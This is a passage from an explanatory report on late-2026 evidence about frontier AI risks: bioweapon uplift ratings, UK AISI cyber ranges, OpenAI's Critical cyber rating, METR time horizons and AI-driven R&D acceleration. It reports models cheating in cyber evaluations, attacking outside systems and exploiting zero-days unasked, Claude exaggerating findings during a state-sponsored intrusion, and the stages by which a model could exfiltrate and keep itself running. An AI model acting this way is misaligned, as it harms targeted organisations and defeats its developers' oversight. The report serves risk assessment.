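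### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave CB-1 uplift, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic now treats its strongest models as CB-1 unless there is compelling evidence against it. It gave this rating to Opus 5 in July 2026, and again to Sonnet 5.5. A CB-1 rating is therefore a precaution, and people who cite it as proof that a model can help a novice make a weapon are overstating it. Opus 4 was one of the models in the novice trial, where any benefit was too small or too uncertain to show up in the main result.

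Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. The evidence for crossing it included the crop exercise, the virus-shell task and reports from red-teamers that the model did work they would otherwise have sought from a consultant. However, the model rarely had ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to extend a user's plan without challenging it. Anthropic also could not test whether the model's biological designs would work. It nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success. It considered the catastrophic risk from new weapons low, though very uncertain and higher than for any previous model.

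Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main evidence from the November system card. Teams again had 16 hours, this time for one scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another about rare earths. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the reports would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 days in the exercise with Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. This time a team of phage experts wrote the best report, which weakens the suggestion from June that the model makes specialists unnecessary, although the tasks were different.

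The same reasoning puts Opus 5.5, released in September, below CB-2, since it saved less time than Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic still placed below that threshold. However, the two models are sometimes close in biological ability. On a protein-design benchmark in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, between Mythos 5.1 at 79.1% and Mythos 5.2 at 85.1%.

thezvi agrees with the November decision but wants to know what result would have changed it. It is a fair complaint. Anthropic sets marks for individual tests, and Mythos 5 passed several of them, yet no stated combination of marks adds up to CB-2. The final judgement depends on how much weight the company gives to weaknesses such as poor originality, and a small improvement from one model to the next will rarely seem large enough to reverse it.

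### OpenAI's and Google's ratings

OpenAI's "High" level in biology is close to CB-1. It applies to a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI began treating models as High in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model could give such help. Its "Critical" level is nearer to CB-2 and covers, among other things, helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra's Critical rating is for cybersecurity, not biology.

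Google's framework sets Critical Capability Levels. The current version, dated 17 April 2026, added a lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these trigger assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before it is critical. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information among the domains where severe risk is most likely to arise, but a rating for Gemini 3 Pro does not carry over to the Gemini 4 line.

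General science benchmarks are a crude check on whether Google's and OpenAI's models are far behind Anthropic's. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic reported scores of 64.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Its own Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, scored 58.7% and 74.6% with their safeguards active. These results are weak evidence about weapons because they come from a competitor and measure ordinary science, but they give no reason to assume that Google's and OpenAI's models are much less useful to a biologist than Anthropic's.

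### Book knowledge and hands-on skill

Critics say that most of these tests measure book knowledge, while people in a laboratory are held back by a lack of skills they can learn only through practice. The novice trial supports this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to keep them free of contamination. The people who used AI most were no more successful at growing cells than those who used it least. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI access lost some confidence in the models, while those without it became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

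Evaluators can partly answer this criticism. Questions on the Virology Capabilities Test cover troubleshooting, which depends more on practical experience than on textbook knowledge. Anthropic accepts much of the criticism and discounts its own results because of it. It says that AI tends to do worse in real settings than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best science out of a model still takes expertise in both the science and the model.

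The trial itself provides a better reply. Researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on manual technique, but it was the easier part, and more than half of the internet group managed it. Participants had far more trouble assembling DNA, a task for which Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Better models could correct these errors of knowledge even if users' manual skill didn't improve. The criticism is right that a quiz score overstates what a beginner can do, but it would be a mistake to expect the need for manual skill to keep providing the same protection.

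It also has much less force for people who already have the skill.

### Novices, trained groups and states

The evidence supports a modest benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025, but the benefit from those of December 2026 is uncertain. Anthropic considered Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model than Mythos 5, to provide limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons. No published result shows a beginner producing a working weapon with a chatbot's help. The precautionary ratings are still sensible, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds and the models have improved since.

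The case for concern is stronger for trained groups. A few people with doctorates already have the laboratory skills that novices lack, can recognise many of a model's mistakes and know what to ask next. Experts in several of Anthropic's exercises reported saving a lot of time, and the company believes that Mythos 5 could raise a well-resourced team's chances. But there has been no physical trial, the exercises were small, most of the reported gains are estimates, and the plans kept failing on feasibility. Current models probably give such groups substantial help with research and planning, but nobody has measured how often that help would turn a failed weapon into a successful one.

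States can hire specialists and build laboratories, so for known weapons a model may add little to what their own scientists can do. New weapons are the greater worry, and the evidence about expert teams is most relevant to them. Restrictions on customers would also do less to stop a state. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. In June it did not believe states were making this a priority, but their intentions could change without any new model.

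## Reading the evidence on cyberattacks

A cyberattack doesn't require a laboratory, so evaluators can directly test far more of the steps than they can for a biological attack. They give a model a goal on a simulated network and see how far it gets. Scores on these tests rose very quickly in 2026.

### How a cyber range works

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. It first asked chatbots questions, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

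Each puzzle tests one skill, while a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) also faulted the puzzles for hardly representing defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services whose weaknesses experts have arranged into a chain. The attack begins with the intruder already on the network.

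The Last Ones, the better known of AISI's first two ranges, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker's goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. It gives the strongest models ten attempts each, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). It reports the average number of steps a model completed and how many attempts reached the end.

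The number of finished attacks is a better guide to danger than the average number of steps completed, because a model that always stops halfway never gets the data. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to complete the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results in May for GPT-5.5 and a newer saved version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview.

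| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | never |
| Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | never |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the simulated network, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

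With only ten attempts per model, any ranking of the models is much less certain than the rise from no completions to several. If nine successes had fallen at random across the two Mythos checkpoints' twenty attempts at The Last Ones, the newer checkpoint would have had six or more of them about 18% of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* records that AISI's first report on GPT-5.5 gave it two completions in ten instead of three. How models reach the goal is also in question, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

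### How fast the scores are rising

AISI also tests models on shorter, self-contained hacking tasks to measure their time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing about 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

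The test had almost no tasks hard enough to measure these models' limits. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even though AISI capped each task at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The human times are also rough, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

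Other groups have found similar rates. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research tested ten professional security experts for comparison and put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. AISI calculated 4.2 months from the software engineering results of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons. The three groups use different tasks, so a quirk of one test set is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

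### Zero Energy

AISI needed a harder range and spent five months building one, called Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with defences such as encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. AISI planted a route to the goal in its earlier ranges, but not in this one.

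Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in OpenAI's Astra line, succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

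The models had to obtain a reusable credential for an administrator account in the research part of the network. AISI told them the goal and gave no hints. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

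Twelve successes out of twelve do not prove that a model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have such a streak about one time in twenty. But even a 78% success rate would be extraordinary on a network that AISI had expected to last into the next year. AISI had already revised its forecasts upwards throughout 2026, and progress still exceeded them, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. AISI plans to test other companies' models next, so there is no comparable result yet for Claude Mythos 5.2.

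### What the ranges leave out

A configuration error made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended by giving the models more initial access to internal systems than they should have had, though no login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise". GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same extra access and still failed, so the error does not explain the difference between the models. But it makes the test poor evidence about whether models can break in from outside. AISI plans a new version with two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

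The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. AISI had switched off some Windows protections because they worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. OpenAI's safeguards were also off.

The most important omission is a security team. The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to what it detected. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a separate benchmark whose results came out in June, agents triggered honeypots (decoys that defenders plant to expose intruders), left warning signs, and performed unevenly from one run to the next.

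Astra is much better than June's models at breaking into systems, but it may be no better at evading detection. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested it on short, well-defined challenges. Astra succeeded every time at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, where GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 94% and 85%. On evading detection, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average of 52%, compared with 51% for Sol. The evasion result is tentative because the set has only 22 challenges across all three skills, but it suggests that a competent security team would catch many of these attacks. However, an attack that takes only a few hours doesn't have to go undetected for long, and many organisations have nobody monitoring their systems at night.

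The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI describing the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve it. The result is a floor for the models' ability on a network like Zero Energy, but they might do worse against a real company that is defending itself.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could by themselves compromise some share of British company networks, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. He notes in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the Zero Energy range may be more secure than many live networks. He also says the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation,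 or that a model could evade a capable security team. Those caveats should not much reassure a company with weaker defences than the range and no security team.

### What "High" and "Critical" mean

OpenAI's two cyber thresholds both refer to exploits for zero-days. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about. OpenAI rates a model High if it can develop such exploits to attack well-defended systems remotely, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

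A model reaches Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish. Unlike a High model, which could still be an assistant to a skilled attacker, a Critical model does the skilled work without a person.

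OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. By 1 September, the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, which is a stronger claim than the precautionary ratings in biology.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws in a browser component that had become public between June and August. Noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which tabulates OpenAI's figures, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on the new set and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%. Astra's lower score may only mean that the newer flaws are harder to exploit, but 39% is still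 a safer measure of its skill than 100%. During the same evaluation, Astra also found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find.

OpenAI also had experts direct Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. The browser attack bypassed the protections meant to confine a malicious page, and the operating system attack gave an ordinary user full control.

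Irregular's results are more mixed. Its FrontierCyber test uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34. Astra also found several zero-days in widely used products. But neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category, "Elite", and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The difficulty grades are predictions, and not very good ones, since Astra solved a larger share of the "Hard" challenges (39%) than of the "Medium" ones (30%).

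Whether Astra deserved its rating in September therefore depends on what counts as "hardened" and how many systems count as "many". OpenAI had described one browser and one operating system, and an outside tester had found a class of targets that Astra could not break. Zero Energy strengthened the case for the rating in December, when a model given a broad goal devised its own attack on a hardened network, although this was a simulation with nobody defending the network. The Critical rating seems justified as a description of what Astra can do alone against many good defences, but it is not a finding that no defence works.

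The rating also does not describe what an ordinary customer can get. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections against both misuse and harmful actions by the model itself. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the models' refusals on cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for Sol. Separate classifiers would block some of the rest.

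### Harm so far

Criminals were already using much weaker models in 2025. That August, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data and extort the victims, and that Claude had helped choose what to steal and how much to demand. Another, with little technical skill, had used Claude to build ransomware and sell it to others, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

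In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a more serious case. A group it calls GTG-1002, which it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring, had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. The attackers got into only a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details.

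This is Anthropic's own account, but it gives evidence on two conditions that no cyber range can test. Someone with serious resources wanted to use a model for attacks and got past its safeguards. The weakest part of the attack was the model's reliability, the part that has improved most since then.

In late 2026, separate AI-assisted attacks targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Straits Times. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took down some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. That is a serious disruption for people who depend on benefits, but nothing in the public reports suggests it came near California's threshold for a catastrophe.

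According to the research institute Epoch AI, sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but only weak evidence against a smaller chance of catastrophe. If the chance were 5% every month, seven months would still pass without a catastrophe about 70% of the time. GPT-5.5 also had safeguards and was well behind Astra.

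### From many intrusions to one catastrophe

Cost would not stop an attacker who had GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. At the median price of its runs, a thousand attempts on networks like Zero Energy would cost about $168,000. Nobody knows what share of attempts on real organisations would succeed, but at that price an attacker could afford to have most of them fail.

But damage from separate intrusions adds up slowly. For example, if each successful intrusion cost its victim $5 million, it would take 200 of them to do $1 billion of damage and 40,000 to reach $200 billion, the low end of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Even then, 200 unrelated intrusions would not meet California's definition, which requires a single incident.

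A single incident becomes very large when the same weakness exists in many places and an attack can spread faster than people can respond. In Irregular's tests, Astra found a previously unknown flaw in several versions of a widely deployed database system, including the latest. Anyone who could reach a vulnerable server could have used the flaw to run commands on it. Irregular is disclosing its findings to the people responsible for the affected products.

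The attacker must also want to destroy things. Extortionists generally need victims who can still pay, and spies prefer to go unnoticed. A government at war has a stronger motive, and it could build destructive malware without AI, as NotPetya showed in 2017. A model could let it attack many more targets at once, or let a smaller government attempt what once took a large team. Harm might also occur without that motive, since AISI found that Astra sometimes attacks outside systems in simulations without being asked.

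To kill many people, an attack would probably have to disable hospitals, power or water for longer than staff could cope by hand. The completed runs of Cooling Tower show that a model can get through a simulated industrial network that has no defenders. Real plants also have manual controls and physical safety devices, and no published test measures how much difference those would make.

A single AI-assisted incident that does more than $1 billion of damage is plausible with the models of December 2026, because people have already caused larger ones without AI. The evidence for hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths is much weaker, since an attack would have to spread widely, be meant to destroy, and be slow to recover from. Cyberattacks alone are a catastrophic risk but hardly an existential one, because people could rebuild after even the worst of these outcomes.

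### What the same models do for defenders

A model that finds software flaws is as useful to defenders as to attackers. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of zero-days, some of them decades old. It then set up Project Glasswing, which lets technology companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Epoch AI puts the initiative's cost at more than $100 million. AISI staff did something similar on a small scale, using several frontier models over two weeks to search a test copy of AISI's research platform for set-up mistakes. They found and fixed several real ones.

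Defenders have two lasting advantages, which are access to their own source code and permission to test their own systems. For now, AI companies also give trusted defenders the strongest cyber abilities first. Careful developers could use this lead to remove many flaws before attackers have comparable models. The lead is temporary, and Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or block some of defenders' legitimate security work at launch.

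After a defender finds a flaw, someone must write a fix, and every organisation that uses the software must install it. Publishing the fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Astra's perfect score on that benchmark, even if familiarity inflated it, supports the NCSC's advice to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.

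Large software companies can probably work at that speed, but a hospital often cannot, because it may have to keep using old equipment that the manufacturer no longer updates. The NCSC advises taking systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them, which is hard to do when patients depend on them. Better models will probably make well-maintained software safer over several years, but until then the danger will be greatest for organisations that cannot install the patches.

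## Reading the evidence on autonomy and automated AI research

An attacker who uses Astra provides the goal, the accounts and the money, and can restart the model when it gets stuck. A model acting against its developer's wishes would have none of that help. It would have to complete long projects without anyone correcting its mistakes, and keep running on computers its developer could not switch off. If it can do neither, it has few ways to stop its developer from correcting it, whatever its tendencies.

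A model that improves other models raises a different problem, even if it never leaves the developer's data centre. It could pass its flaws on to its successor, and people would have less time to examine each version before the next one arrived. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable AI models, which then do the same. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose ways to track whether automating research and development (R&D) speeds up capabilities more than safety work, and whether human oversight can keep pace. They doubt that benchmark scores are enough, because the scores may not reflect how much of the real work a company has automated.

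### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon. Its headline figure uses a 50% success rate, whereas AISI uses 80% for its cyber horizons.

METR starts by timing human experts on each task. No existing set of tasks was both easy enough for the oldest models and hard enough for the newest, so METR combined three, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. One contains 66 small pieces of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, has problems on which most experts can make progress if they have a full eight hours. METR then has each model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the results:

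P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. The horizon describes how hard the work is, not how long the model runs, so a model might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes an expert five hours.

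A long horizon also doesn't mean a model is dependable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% horizon is often more relevant for a model working against its developer, because a single failed step could expose it. The 50% horizon matters more when the model can fail without consequence and try again.

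The newsletter Understanding AI reports METR's 50% time horizons as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling about every 4.7 months.

This trend is good evidence that models can do longer technical work alone, but weaker evidence that they could manage a long project in a hostile environment. The tasks are mainly software engineering, and they have clear goals and solutions that evaluators can check. A model trying to survive outside its developer's control would have no instructions, and it would face changing goals and people who react to it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to the graph's prominence. Second Thoughts argues that the original study provides little evidence about when AI will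 be able to replace most office workers, though people often treat the trend as a countdown to that point.

### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Too few of the tasks take people that long, so the curve has to extend past the data, where small changes in the results change the estimate greatly.

The effect can be large. The Opus 4.5 figures imply a curve on which the odds of success fall by a third each time a task doubles in length. If a stronger model had a curve of the same shape, its horizon would be 32 hours if it completed 60% of 16-hour tasks, 68 hours if it completed 70%, and 171 hours if it completed 80%. With only ten 16-hour tasks in the test, two more successes would raise the horizon from 32 hours to 171.

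METR encountered this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its estimates of the model's time horizon were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on choices in the analysis. If the model's success rate falls with task length along a curve shaped like that of Opus 4.5, those estimates correspond to success on about 45%, 70% and 84% of 16-hour tasks. One analysis choice, how to treat runs in which the model cheats, can change any model's score this much.

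Even the lowest of the three figures is more than a normal working day. Readers can reasonably conclude that Sol could do a day's skilled software work about half the time, but not that it could do ten times more than an earlier model with a horizon of 27 hours. METR later evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, before its September release, according to METR's *Updates*. A single horizon figure will mean little for models at that level until METR has enough tasks that take people weeks.

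### Whether a model could copy itself and keep running

AISI has tested some of the abilities a model would need to spread by itself. Its RepliBench benchmark, published in April 2025, divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money or computing power, getting a copy of the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing that copy elsewhere, and keeping it running for a long time. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families.

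The best model in the first round, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they had trouble passing cloud companies' identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. AISI later reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

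These results cover separate parts of the job. If a model had a 60% chance of success at each of the four stages and failure at any stage ended the attempt, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. It might get several attempts, but each one would give the developer a chance to notice. The tests also used simplified settings, where nobody was looking for the escaped copy or trying to shut it down.

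The models have improved a lot since then. Astra's success in the Zero Energy range suggests that weak internal security would no longer be much of a barrier. Keeping a stolen copy running is a more lasting obstacle. The largest models need several expensive chips for each copy, so an escaped model would have to keep paying for them or keep using them without the owners noticing. Current models probably have most of the separate skills that self-replication needs, but the evidence does not establish that an escaped model could keep running for months while its developer, cloud companies and governments were trying to find it.

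### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Much of the evidence on automated AI research comes from inside a single company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, and it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements of the computing power used for training, staffing figures, internal surveys and records of how much code employees produced. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, but the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. thezvi, who quotes much of the report, notes that Anthropic withheld some relevant information in a few cases.

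The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. METR found that Anthropic's progress on this index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement was similar but less precise. Most staff on the project believed that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

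METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that they could have sustained it for so long.

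Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. That is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but readers cannot check the 80% figure, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

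METR does not take payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also criticised Anthropic's own account in a separate review published the same day. Not taking payment and being willing to criticise Anthropic make METR more credible, but they do not make up for the missing evidence.

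### How sturdy the 1.9 is

The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

That drop could mean Anthropic was unusually slow in the earlier period. METR lists this as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration, because a low starting rate makes a later rate look faster by comparison. If Anthropic's normal rate was a quarter higher than the earlier rate METR measured, the estimate of 1.9 falls to about 1.5.

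The result also depends heavily on three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These models make it much harder to argue that capabilities jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and then continued to improve at the old rate. thezvi notes that one could argue this from the public models alone. However, nobody outside Anthropic can test the unreleased models, and METR did not have unrestricted access either.

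Capabilities have also accelerated before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that three of four measures sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The trend for those models was roughly two to three times as fast as for earlier ones, so a change in training methods can produce a speed-up as large as the one METR found. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, did not accelerate, so a speed-up on some tests may not appear on others.

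METR's index also concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, where training tends to work best. In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam made a related argument against talk of an intelligence explosion, based on his reading of OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His argument counts more against the idea that models are already replacing researchers than against METR's finding, because a model that cannot finish a research project alone can still save a researcher a lot of time.

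METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. Some of the growth rates it examined had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. METR's estimates vary widely, but most indicate a substantial acceleration, though the evidence that AI caused most of it is weaker.

### What researchers gain from their own models

Anthropic's employees report much larger productivity gains than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought and individual productivity gains are not the same as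 company-wide gains.

In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with the AI tools of the time, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. This is a strong reason to distrust self-reports of speed, though the slowdown itself is weak evidence about 2026 because the tools have improved greatly since then.

The amount of code is a more objective measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

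METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argued that if the code is as good and as concise as it used to be, the figure still implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output in every standard economic model he tried. In one common model, output is the product of coding and other work, each raised to the power of its share of the job. If coding made up a third of the job, eight times the code would double output, because the cube root of eight is two. Kwa's assumption about code quality is the weak point, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him.

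Outside estimates from earlier in the year were lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, put the speed-up for research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6x, up from 1.4x at the start of 2026. After the announcement, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a fourfold gain would require AI to be as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, and called this very unlikely.

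Even if researchers really became four times as productive, models would not improve four times as fast. Experiments also need chips, and a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the result. A company's employees can therefore feel many times faster while its models improve twice as fast, and both figures can be correct.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its own line

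Anthropic has a capability threshold for AI-driven acceleration. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that in March 2025 Anthropic planned stronger protections if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or speed up the scaling of AI too much. Anthropic updated the threshold in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one year.

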